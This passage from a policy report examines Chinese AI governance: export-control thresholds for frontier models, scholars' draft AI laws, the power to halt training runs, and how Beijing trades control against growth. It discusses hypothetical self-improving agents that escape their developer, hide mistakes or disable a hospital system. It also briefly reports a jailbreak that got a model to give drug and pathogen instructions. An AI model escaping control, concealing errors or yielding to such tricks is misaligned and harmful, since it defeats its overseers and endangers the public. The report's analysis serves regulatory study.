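The parameter test is easy to apply if it counts all parameters. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion and V4 Pro has fewer. If the test counted only active parameters, both models would fall far below two trillion.

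The compute test requires an estimate, and for a mixture-of-experts model the usual formula counts only the active parameters:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training Kimi K3 takes about 6 × 104 billion = 6.24 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at about 160 trillion tokens. V4 Pro would need about 340 trillion, because it takes less than half as many operations per token. Both numbers are more than ten times the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its 2024 model, V3. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on 40 trillion tokens, for example, the total would be about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold.

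Putting the total number of parameters into the formula is an easy mistake, and would make Kimi K3 seem to reach 10²⁶ FLOP after only six trillion tokens. The correct formula also omits some computation. Models increasingly learn by attempting tasks and receiving scores, which takes computing power too. In a loop like the one Zhipu plans, agents might use more computing power to produce the training data than the new model uses to learn from it. A self-improving system might therefore meet the test only if that computation counts towards the 10²⁶ FLOP.

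Kimi K3 also met the ranking test on at least some measures when Moonshot released it in July 2026. Independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, according to AKE's *China* (2026). V4 Pro was already about eight months behind the frontier in April, by the US government's estimate, and several companies have released stronger models since. V4 Pro's rank would depend on the benchmark and on whether versions of the same model are ranked separately.

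| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | Only with about 160 trillion tokens; unlikely | Only with about 340 trillion tokens; very unlikely |
| Two trillion parameters | Yes | No |
| Global top ten | Yes at release, on several benchmarks | Doubtful today |
| Are the weights already public? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the draft control the published weights? | No | No |

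The last two rows matter most. The draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers, so Kimi K3's published weights would be outside the controls even though the model meets two of the tests. But Moonshot might still need a licence to sell its unpublished training code and data to a foreign company.

The exclusion would not cover a new model before its release. Suppose Moonshot finishes a successor with three trillion parameters. It would need an ordinary licence to install the model on a foreign bank's servers. But if it first published the weights under an automatic licence, the bank could download them freely. A developer willing to publish its weights could therefore avoid the closer review that comes with an ordinary licence.

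### How other regulators could use the thresholds

The draft seems to be the first Chinese rule to define frontier models by their scale or capability. Older rules classify services by their audience, their content or the setting in which people use them. Framework 3.0 sets no numerical threshold for a system's level of intelligence. The new thresholds already have some legal effect, because the registration duty applies to the technologies in the draft.

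The draft requires a laboratory to act before it sends a model abroad. A domestic safety rule could use the same definition but require the laboratory to notify officials before it trains such a model or lets one work on a successor. The Ministry of Science and Technology is well placed to apply the definition this way, because it issued the draft with MOFCOM and helps decide which AI projects need an expert ethics review. If it added models above the thresholds to the projects that need review, the Shanghai laboratory could no longer argue that its successor model was too harmless to qualify.

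Compute and parameter count would work best for an early notice, since the laboratory knows both before training begins. But self-improvement would weaken both tests. Suppose the laboratory trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its agents then find a way to get the same performance with a third of the compute. The next model could be just as capable with only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The agents could weaken the parameter test in the same way, by making a model with 1.9 trillion parameters as good as one with 2.1 trillion.

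A ranking test would still cover these more efficient models, and it would not need rewriting as the technology advances. But public rankings include only models that outsiders can test, so a laboratory would have to run the benchmarks on an unreleased model itself or give an official evaluator access. The results would also come after training, when the model might already be in use. A sensible rule would therefore use compute or parameters to decide when a laboratory must give notice, and test results to decide which safeguards it needs.

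None of the three thresholds measures how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI. A small agent that runs hundreds of experiments a night could matter more for self-improvement than a huge model that only answers questions. Officials could use the thresholds to decide which laboratories to visit, but inspectors would still have to ask what the agents do there.

### Leakage, bargaining or safety?

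There is a good case that the draft is meant to stop valuable technology from leaking abroad and has little to do with safety. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that updating the catalogue helps keep foreign countries from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. The list also includes methods for making solar cells, which raise no concerns about loss of human control, and the previous revision protected China's lead in batteries.

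The draft could also give Beijing leverage in talks with Washington. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so. Many start-ups and research institutes abroad now depend on these models, so even an unused power to restrict them could be valuable.

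MOFCOM gives safety reasons for the draft. Its spokesperson said that technology for generating malicious code could fall into the hands of non-state groups or malicious organisations and endanger national and common security, and repeated Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. Some of the draft's entries support this explanation, such as the proposed bans on exporting AI that generates malicious code and methods for making pathogens more dangerous. The exemption for online services also makes some sense for safety, because a developer can monitor how customers use a model on its servers and cut off their access.

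But a rule designed mainly for safety would be strictest about open releases, since nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The draft instead requires an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one bank's servers, where a contract could limit its use, but offers an automatic licence to publish the same model for everyone.

This exception fits poorly with the leakage explanation too, because an open release gives foreign competitors the weights for free. It makes more sense if officials want to keep the benefits of open models for now but leave themselves room to change course. MOFCOM still learns from an automatic licence application what a company plans to release. If a future model alarmed officials, MOFCOM could remove the exception for models above the thresholds and review each release beforehand. That would keep a dangerous model from spreading, but the laboratory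 could still use it in China to build the next one.

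## What would a national AI law add?

A national AI law could give officials powers that CAC and the ministries cannot give themselves, above all the power to require a licence before a laboratory trains a dangerous model. China has no such law, and Legal 500 found no published official draft. In November 2026 NDRC promised to speed up work on one. The best clues to its likely contents are four proposals by legal scholars. Only the proposal from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) offers a clear way to stop a training run before it starts.

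### How the AI law left the plans and came back

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI Law that it was preparing for the National People's Congress. The 2025 plan dropped the name and referred only to legislative work for AI's "healthy development". According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued that the approach was evolving and had not stalled. She expected the government to add AI rules to laws already under revision, issue "small, fast, and targeted" regulations, and build up to a comprehensive law later.

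Her forecast has partly come true. On 25 August 2026 the justice minister presented a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a safety regime for self-driving cars, according to People's Daily's *NPC Standing Committee Reviews Several Draft Laws* (2026). Local legislatures are also writing AI rules, which Liaowang's *Local Governments Explore AI Legislation* (2026) describes as exploratory work for national ones.

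The comprehensive law returned to the agenda in May 2026, when the State Council promised in its new plan to "speed up" work on it. In its own plan, published the same day, the legislature more cautiously told the bodies concerned to research and draft AI legislation, with deliberation "as circumstances permit" (视情安排审议). On 31 July, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi also promised faster progress on an AI law, according to TMTPost's *NDRC to Speed Up the AI Law* (2026).

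At a news conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of NDRC's innovation and high-tech department, said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法) to form the main structure of an AI legal system, according to Caixin. It would also speed up separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and establish safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle. Those standards could cover a model during training, before its release. But Wang's reported remarks don't mention a deadline, a lead regulator or any power to halt AI development or use. The news conference was mainly about AI Plus and economic growth, as China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports.

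Legislative plans are poor predictors of when rules will be adopted. Geopolitechs notes that officials repeatedly added the rules on protecting children online to such plans and removed them before adopting them. Cowhig (2026), a translator of Chinese texts, writes that the legislature will discuss an AI law in 2027 and pass it then or in 2028, but cites no official timetable.

### What the scholars propose

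None of the four proposals is a government draft. They may still influence one, because their authors include government advisers, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* calls expert drafts a typical first step towards legislation, but says legislators vary in how much they rely on them.

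A group led by Zhou Hui of CASS published version 1.0 of the Model Law in August 2023 and version 3.0 in March 2025. Cowhig reproduces a chatbot's answer that lists version 4.0 as the latest. Zhang Linghan led a rival draft by scholars in March 2024, which CSET translated (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who helped write the Model Law, describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary and Zhang's draft as flexible and tiered.

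| | CASS Model Law | Zhang's scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new National AI Office | Existing ministries, each in its own field, with a coordination mechanism above them |
| Permits | Needed for activities on a "negative list" | Needed only where other laws or regulations require them |
| Most capable models | Social responsibility reports and human control | "Critical AI" needs registration, a security unit, yearly risk assessments and an emergency plan |
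| Open source | Incentives, and easier use of copyrighted training data | Exempt from the law if free |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, with internal and official channels | No specific protection |
| Liability | A "safe harbour" from some copyright claims | Providers pay if they breached their duties; for critical AI, they must prove they were not at fault |

The entries on the Model Law's regulator and its duties for the most capable models come from Webster's summary of the 2023 version (*Forum*, 2023). The other entries reflect version 3.0, which keeps the negative list, as its drafters describe it in Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025).

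In the imaginary case, the Shanghai laboratory's successor model disabled a hospital's booking system. Zhang's liability rule would have helped the hospital by making the laboratory prove that it was not at fault. The laboratory would most likely have had to do so only if the successor counted as critical AI and the laboratory as its "provider". A company that has provided the model to nobody would dispute both.

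The exemption for open-source AI is very broad, given that China's leading laboratories publish their weights. Zhang seems to have become more cautious about it. In a 2025 essay, she and He Jiaxin argued that developers should escape liability only if they make no money from a model, disclose their data sources, publish risk assessments and fix vulnerabilities. Moonshot, which seeks income from its open models, would probably not qualify.

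Scholars at Nanjing University published a third proposal in April 2026. It is 13 pages long, less than half the length of either of the first two, because its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short "basic law" with separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. NDRC similarly plans one basic law accompanied by more specific ones, though there is no evidence that it took the idea from Nanjing. The Nanjing proposal would ban some uses of AI, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, list high-risk activities, and set separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users.

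Zhejiang University released version 2.0 of its proposal on 7 November 2026. According to a Cover News report that Cowhig translated, its rules on agents cover authorisation, access to other companies' apps, and liability. A user must be able to define an agent's task and powers, how long those powers last, and whether the agent may delegate them. If a user asks an agent to compare prices at two restaurants, for example, the agent may not order a meal.

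### Could an authority stop a training run?

Suppose the Shanghai laboratory's agents have designed another successor and started a three-month training run, and an official fears that people will not be able to control the result.

Zhang's draft would help the official because it covers the development of AI as well as services, so the laboratory could not escape it by keeping the model internal, as it can under the Interim Measures. But Article 95 exempts "AI scientific research activities" without defining them. The laboratory would call the run an experiment, and the official would answer that the company is developing a product. The laboratory's argument would be strongest while its agents were looking for new training methods, the work that matters most for self-improvement.

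If the law did apply, the official could question staff, copy records and inspect the site of a suspected violation. If there was evidence that the laboratory was using its chips for illegal development, the official could, with a superior's approval, seize the chips and so end the run. For serious violations, provincial or national authorities could also suspend the business and impose a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. By comparison, the top fine in the 2022 algorithm provisions is 100,000 yuan.

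These powers all depend on a violation, and a dangerous training run might not be one. Article 77 requires developers of general AI to use "value alignment" (training a model to act in line with human values), assess its safety regularly and report the results. A laboratory that truthfully reported alarming results would have complied. The official could cite the general duty to ensure safety in Article 7, but that duty concerns "products and services", and the successor is not yet either. Article 56 lets developers of critical AI interrupt a system in an emergency, but gives officials no matching power.

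The successor might not count as critical AI anyway. The category includes foundation models (large general-purpose models) that reach a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use". If a model must meet all three conditions, even a highly capable one would not qualify if it had only a few dozen users inside a company. The draft sets no numerical thresholds. Legislators could now borrow some from the proposed export controls, but they would have to drop the condition on use to cover such a model. Officials would also have to find the model, because the company has to register it only after they notify the company that its AI is critical.

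Under the Model Law, the official could stop the run more directly, by refusing a permit. If the regulator put "AI that carries out most of the research on its successor" on the negative list, the laboratory would need a permit before it started. The official could refuse it without proving that the laboratory had done anything wrong, and a run without a permit would be a violation. But if the regulator listed only medical and financial uses, the permit system would give officials no more control over the laboratory than they have today.

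Zhou has since proposed a stronger power. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarised in late 2025, he called for a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. It would have strict triggers to prevent abuse. A suspension could apply to every Chinese laboratory at once, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by complying. Zhou described the safety valve as a further step after a comprehensive law passes.

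The Nanjing proposal would leave the regulation of self-improving AI mostly to later legislation. It does not ban using AI to build a successor. An agent that runs experiments might count as high-risk, because the proposal's high-risk list includes systems whose capacity for automated decision-making may cause systemic risk. But according to AI Safety in China, the proposal deliberately leaves specifics to subordinate rules, so a power to halt training would probably have to come from Chen's separate statute on risk.

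The Zhejiang proposal's rules on authorisation let the person who assigned a task suspend or revoke the agent's powers. In a laboratory, that person works for the company, so these rules would not help the official, but they could make the company's own control more reliable. An agent may not expand its powers by reinterpreting its task or by using other tools, so an agent told to improve a data filter would need new permission before changing the training code. The rule on delegation would force the laboratory to decide in advance whether its agents may hand work to other agents.

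Officials can use a power to stop training only if they hear about the run in time. The Model Law's whistleblower article could matter as much as its permits, because engineers are usually the first to know about a run. Concordia AI reports that the article covers people who reveal major potential harms or the deliberate distortion of safety assessments. The existing ethics rules let an engineer report a violation, but the Model Law would also ban retaliation and penalise companies that retaliate.

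### The case for a comprehensive law

Zhou argues that the present rules are fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly enforced, and that nobody's authority is clear. He opposes developing AI first and regulating it later, because AI's risks affect whole systems. He also thinks a law would give China more influence over global rules. *AI Legislation* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) also lists the unclear choice of regulator as one of five main problems with China's current approach.

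This complaint applies well to self-improving AI, because no agency clearly has the job of monitoring unreleased models. A law could assign that job. It could also create a real training licence, which departmental measures cannot. A State Council regulation could create one too, probably sooner, but a national law would give it the firmest basis.

In Legal Daily's *Give Priority to Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development* (2026), Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, says the law should focus on who decides what, and by which procedure. Such a law could name the authority that may halt a training run, the evidence that authority needs, and the deadline for reviewing its order. It could leave the technical thresholds to regulations that officials can change quickly, and it would not need to predict how AI will improve itself.

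### The case against

Zhi Zhenfeng, who also works at CASS, told Legal Daily that China should first regulate AI field by field and write a unified law when the time is right. Legislators would need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the current rules work. Zhi fears that a law covering everything would contain little more than vague principles. In April 2026, two articles in state media similarly argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology.

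Rigidity is a good objection to detailed rules, but a much weaker one to a short law that assigns powers. If the legislature had fixed a compute threshold in 2023, more efficient training might already have made it useless. The case for waiting also depends on officials being able to learn from small failures and legislate afterwards, as they did with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but the first serious failure of self-improving AI could be irreversible.

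Opponents also worry about the burden on companies still trying to catch up with American ones. Zhi wants the law to put innovation first and remove obstacles to AI's development. Requiring a licence for every AI product would hurt start-ups, but only a few Chinese companies have the chips to train frontier models, so a licence for those training runs would affect very few firms. But these are the firms Beijing most wants to succeed, and a three-month wait for a permit could double their models' lag behind the best American ones.

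Zhou acknowledged in 2025 that China's legal scholars did not agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include the supply of data, stronger algorithm filing and clearer liability, but not self-improvement. A law based on those priorities might not add any power over a laboratory's internal models.

### Which agencies would gain or lose?

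CAC has the most to lose from a National AI Office, because a new body that issued its own permits would take over the most important decisions. If the leadership placed the office inside CAC, CAC would instead gain authority over research, which it now lacks. MIIT and the science ministry would then lose some of the influence over unreleased models that ethics review gives them.

Zhang's draft would change less for the ministries. Each would keep its own field, and NDRC would be a natural choice to run the coordination mechanism, since the leadership apparently gave it a similar task after ChatGPT appeared. Because the draft exempts scientific research, ethics review would remain the main check on that research, which would suit the science ministry. But a laboratory that improves its own models doesn't clearly fall within any one regulator's field, so CAC, MIIT and the science ministry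 could all claim it, or each could leave it to the others.

Zhou's safety valve would give the hardest decision to the State Council. This would settle disputes between ministries and prevent a ministry that promotes AI from blocking the order alone. But it would be slower to use, because officials would have to convince the country's top administrators that a training run was dangerous while the run was still under way.

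## When control and growth conflict, which wins?

China has usually put growth first when a danger was only predicted. It has put control first when the issue was political speech, and after accidents that the public could see. Three accounts of Chinese AI policy explain different parts of this record, and five cases from 2018 to 2026 help distinguish between them. Two of the cases, on assisted driving and gene editing, have little to do with frontier AI, but they show how Beijing acts after something has gone badly wrong.

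### Three accounts of Chinese AI policy

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argue that Chinese policy depends on how strong leaders believe the country's technology and economy are. Leaders want both control and growth, but control reduces growth, so they impose more of it when they think China can tolerate the loss. Sheehan and Singer would therefore expect Beijing to tighten the rules when it believes both technology and the economy are strong, and to loosen them when it believes both are weak.

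| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some fields | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022 | Softer rules |
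| Since early 2025 | Strong, after DeepSeek | Weak | Unsettled |

The years before 2020 fit the account less well than the rest, because the economy was growing steadily and there were still few rules. Confidence in technology therefore seems to matter more than growth. The present is a bigger problem because technology and the economy now point in opposite directions, which Sheehan and Singer acknowledge makes Beijing harder to predict. The picture was still mixed in 2026. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified, while the economy grew by a moderate 4.5% in the third quarter, helped by technology exports.

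Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's AI rules are more lenient than they look. She says the government makes AI policy but also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them strictly. Officials and judges also read each new law as a signal of what the leadership wants, and they take a softened law as a sign to go easy on the industry. She thinks leaders would respond decisively to a clear danger, but AI's dangers are uncertain, and the harm may be irreversible by the time leaders see it. She therefore predicts lenient rules followed by a late and forceful reaction, as happened with Covid-19 and the energy crisis of 2021. According to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, she expects regulation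 to relax again after that.

The remaining account puts political control of information first. It holds that the Party's rule depends on controlling what people read, and that CAC, which writes most of the AI rules, still thinks like the content regulator it began as. If this is right, officials would keep their demands about speech even when they relax all their others, and would take other risks seriously only when those risks affect public opinion.

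Alex Colville comes close to this view in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He made a harmless request in English to three leading Chinese models, asking them to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's work to preserve ethnic cultures instead. Yet in a later article for the same outlet, he reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave accurate instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax after a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before.

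Angela Zhang also finds strict control of information alongside friendly treatment of the industry. The accounts differ mainly on what happens to risks unrelated to speech.

### Generative AI, April to July 2023

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. The draft required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and of everything their models wrote, which no language model developer can do. It gave them three months to retrain any model that produced illegal content. The final version, published in July, required only appropriate measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted research that does not provide services to the public.

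Scholars had held roundtables and published suggestions for changing the draft. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month earlier, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The economy was weak, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June, and leaders had seen from ChatGPT how far behind Chinese companies were.

Sheehan and Singer's account explains the softening well, because leaders felt weak on both counts, and Angela Zhang's account explains it too. The speech-first account explains why the demand that models uphold "core socialist values" survived. The case therefore doesn't show which account is right, and all these writers already knew the outcome when they wrote.

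The number of generative AI services that completed filing rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. This counts somewhat against the view that controlling speech comes first. Sheehan and Singer suggest that officials may have come to fear chatbots less than social media, because a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one user, while a viral post can reach millions.

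### AI companions, December 2025 to April 2026

The companion rules are a better test, because CAC wrote them after all three accounts had appeared. The final version of 10 April 2026 was less strict for most companies than the December 2025 draft. It covers only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", which excludes tutoring bots and office assistants. If a user talks about suicide, a human no longer has to take over the conversation, but the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China concludes that CAC removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale.

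CAC tightened protections for children, though. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need parental consent for users under 14.

*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) predicted in February that CAC would probably not apply such strict duties to every chatbot, because this would damage China's competitiveness. It argued that China's rapid progress had made regulators bolder, but not bold enough to go that far. The prediction was correct, although Singer and Sheehan's general theory gives no firm prediction for a year of strong technology and a weak economy.

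Angela Zhang's account also predicts the softening, but not the stricter protection of children. The final rules still constrained companies. Chen's *Are we human?* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom humanlike agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before the rules took effect on 15 July.

The speech-first account is the weakest explanation here, because emotional dependence on a chatbot is not a political opinion. Its defenders could argue that public anger over a child's suicide is a political risk, but almost any serious harm could cause public anger, so the account would then no longer predict anything.

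China had seen no highly publicised case of this kind when CAC published the draft. Singer and Sheehan trace the concern to the United States, especially the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Chinese policy experts often cited it. TC260 listed dependence on humanlike AI in its safety framework of September 2025, and CAC's draft followed three months later.

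### OpenClaw, spring 2026

OpenClaw is agent software from outside China that can operate a person's computer while they are away. It became very popular in China in early 2026, and central and local officials reacted in opposite ways within the same week.

On 11 March, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had been warned not to install OpenClaw on office devices. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* reports that on the same day, a national vulnerability database affiliated with a ministry published advice on reducing the risks.

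Three days later, Shenzhen's Longgang district held an OpenClaw conference with Moonshot, whose engineers installed the software for free. Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports that the district offered companies subsidies of up to 2 million yuan a year for agent projects, and that a high-tech zone in Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan in funding. An official in an eastern province told Nikkei that local governments have to talk about AI constantly, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind".

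National bodies were also divided. A state-backed computing platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, according to China Policy. Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster* notes that Premier Li Qiang's work report that month mentioned agents for the first time.

TC260's long report on agent threats and the agent guidelines of May 2026 came next, and neither is binding. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named "behavioral loss-of-control" as a risk of agents and, in the same answer, repeated the goal of more than 70% adoption by 2027.

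Angela Zhang's account predicts most of this, because officials promoted the technology and kept the general rules soft. Sheehan and Singer's account predicts hesitation at best. Officials feared a security breach in a government office or a bank, which the speech-first account misses. They acted early to protect the state's own computers and gave almost everyone else advice. This suggests that the Party's first priority is its own security in general, of which control of speech is only one part.

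### Assisted driving after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, and three university students died. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on as it approached roadworks. The system warned the driver, who took over seconds before the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h.

Carmakers had been competing to advertise such systems as "smart driving". MIIT had tightened its supervision of software updates a month before the crash, and it moved much faster afterwards. On 16 April it called in the carmakers and told them to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and to test software properly before sending it to customers. In September it published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, meant to apply from 2027.

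MIIT continued to support the technology, and in December 2025 it gave two car models conditional approval to drive themselves in limited situations. This sequence of loose rules, a sudden tightening and renewed support is close to what Angela Zhang predicts. Sheehan and Singer could point out that Chinese carmakers were strong enough to bear stricter rules, but that does not explain why MIIT acted 18 days after a fatal crash. The speech-first account barely applies to motorway safety.

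### Gene editing after He Jiankui

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules from 2003 already prohibited this, but they carried no serious penalties. Investigators in Guangdong province found that he had forged his ethics approval.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, because no law specifically made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The legislature then made it a crime in an amendment to the Criminal Law, which took effect in March 2021 and allows prison sentences of up to seven years.

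The genetics scandal also affected other sciences. The leadership approved a national science and technology ethics committee in 2019, and the general ethics review measures of 2023 continued that effort. AI researchers in China may therefore one day have to go through a review procedure that arose partly from the scandal.

Only Angela Zhang's account predicts this sequence, although she was writing about AI. But He Jiankui's case is weak evidence of what leaders would do when safety and growth conflict. The ban cost China very little because few companies hoped to make money from edited babies, and a ban on self-improving AI would cost far more.

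### Accidents and forecasts

Zhang Linghan, who led one of the scholars' drafts of an AI law, presents this habit of reacting as a strength. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), she writes that China's rules respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". The five cases mostly support her description, though the event that prompted officials to act was not always an accident and did not always happen in China.

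| Case | What moved officials | First response | Binding rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Draft rules after four months | After eight and a half months |
| AI companions | Deaths in the United States and a lawsuit of October 2024 | Draft rules after 14 months | After almost 21 months |
| OpenClaw | Rapid adoption and security risks, early 2026 | Warnings in March 2026 | None for agents in general |
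| Assisted driving | A fatal crash, March 2025 | Meeting with carmakers after 18 days | Planned for 2027 |
| Gene editing | The birth of edited twins, November 2018 | Investigation within days | After 27 months |

China has mostly responded to forecasts of danger with texts that have no legal force. Geopolitechs observed in September 2025 that CAC had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI. TC260's warnings about loss of control and self-improvement have not so far led to a binding rule.

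The clearest exception is MOFCOM's October 2026 proposal to control exports of the largest models, which did not follow any known accident. But the proposal also serves China's economic interests, so MOFCOM did not have to choose between control and growth.

Angela Zhang's account fits the five cases best, with two corrections. Officials rarely soften their demands about political speech, and they protect the state and children sooner than they protect everyone else. Sheehan and Singer's account better explains why officials soften a rule in one year and not in another.

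### Conflicts that self-improvement would sharpen

Reviews take time, and Chinese laboratories are in a hurry. A company's ethics committee and the outside experts normally have 30 days each to decide. Those 60 days are two thirds of the roughly three months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one. If a laboratory's agents produced a better version every week, eight newer versions would exist by the time the experts approved the first. Officials could instead approve the improvement process once, but then nobody outside the laboratory would check the versions it produced.

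Secrecy would hinder outside testing. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leaders, and some of the company's staff have handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A system that designs its own successors would be far more sensitive than a chatbot, so the security services would want as few people as possible to see it. But a good safety test requires giving independent testers full access.

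Local officials may also ignore the central government's caution, as they did with OpenClaw. The China Media Project points out that provincial governments constantly flouted environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. It also describes the self-driving company Hello Auto, which planned to have 70,000 vehicles in China by 2027. In late 2025, months after MIIT's meeting with the carmakers, one of Hello Auto's test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan. An industry insider doubted that the company could have collected enough road data in the six months since its founding. Hardly any rules apply to self-improving AI, so a city could ignore the central government's caution without breaking one.

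Beijing would face a conflict over employment even if AI obeyed every instruction. Leaders want AI to raise productivity, but they fear the unrest that mass unemployment could bring. Hefei's OpenClaw measures, for example, promote one-person companies while many people worry about finding work. According to Lawfare, a Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not lawfully fire an employee on the grounds that AI had taken the job. The ruling protects existing employees but does not help graduates whom companies never hire. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) finds that China's tools are less developed for this kind of disruption than for misuse and technical failure. Self-improving AI would leave less time to develop them. If agents went from doing a tenth of an accountant's work to nearly all of it within a year, neither courts nor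 retraining programmes could keep up.

The hardest conflict is between the Party's demand for control and an AI system that no one can fully direct. In the past, leaders could loosen control to help the industry and tighten it again later, as they did with technology companies in 2020. They may not be able to regain control of a system that has already escaped its developer.

If Chinese leaders loosen rules when they feel behind, as Sheehan and Singer's account suggests, an American breakthrough in self-improving AI would encourage them to relax safeguards just as Chinese laboratories hurried to copy it. If a Chinese laboratory made the breakthrough first, leaders would feel confident enough to tighten the rules, but the system might already be difficult to stop.

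### Would there be time to react?

The greatest weakness of these comparisons is that a fast-improving system may leave no time to write a rule after an accident. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months later. At that pace, a laboratory would release two models in the time it took to bring the generative AI rules into force, and six or seven in the time it took to change the Criminal Law after He Jiankui's experiment. If AI did more of the research, the laboratory could release many more.

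Officials can give orders much faster than they can write laws. MIIT took only 18 days to act after the Xiaomi crash, and the leadership would probably act within hours in a real emergency. But an order to stop an agent that has already escaped may be impossible to carry out, whereas carmakers could withdraw a faulty update and the authorities could stop He Jiankui's work.

The earlier accidents were also easy to recognise. Everyone could see the burnt-out car in Anhui, and He Jiankui announced his experiment himself. A model that had learned to hide its mistakes might cause no visible damage for months.

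The choice of cases could also mislead. Officials eventually acted in all five, and dangers they overlooked left less of a record. Officials may therefore act more slowly and less reliably than these cases suggest.

The first serious accident with self-improving AI may well happen in the United States. That could work in Beijing's favour, because the companion rules show that Chinese officials learn from American accidents. But those rules took effect almost 21 months after the Florida lawsuit, and the best Chinese models could match the American ones in capability in about three months.

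## Would Beijing agree with other countries to limit self-improving AI?

Beijing would probably exchange warnings about AI accidents with other countries, and might agree on common tests. For now, it would very probably refuse a binding limit on self-improving AI. It has set up a dialogue and an incident channel with the United States, but neither requires anyone to slow down. Washington has not proposed a binding limit either, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to a serious offer.

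### What China has agreed to so far

China made its clearest commitment in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement followed the first official US-China meeting on AI, held in Geneva that May, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). It probably required neither side to give up much, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

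Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials at first gave the Americans a "cold shoulder" on AI safety, partly because of export controls. They changed their minds when they saw little downside to talking. The Trump administration then dismissed AI safety until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it, and the two governments did not agree to resume talks until May 2026.

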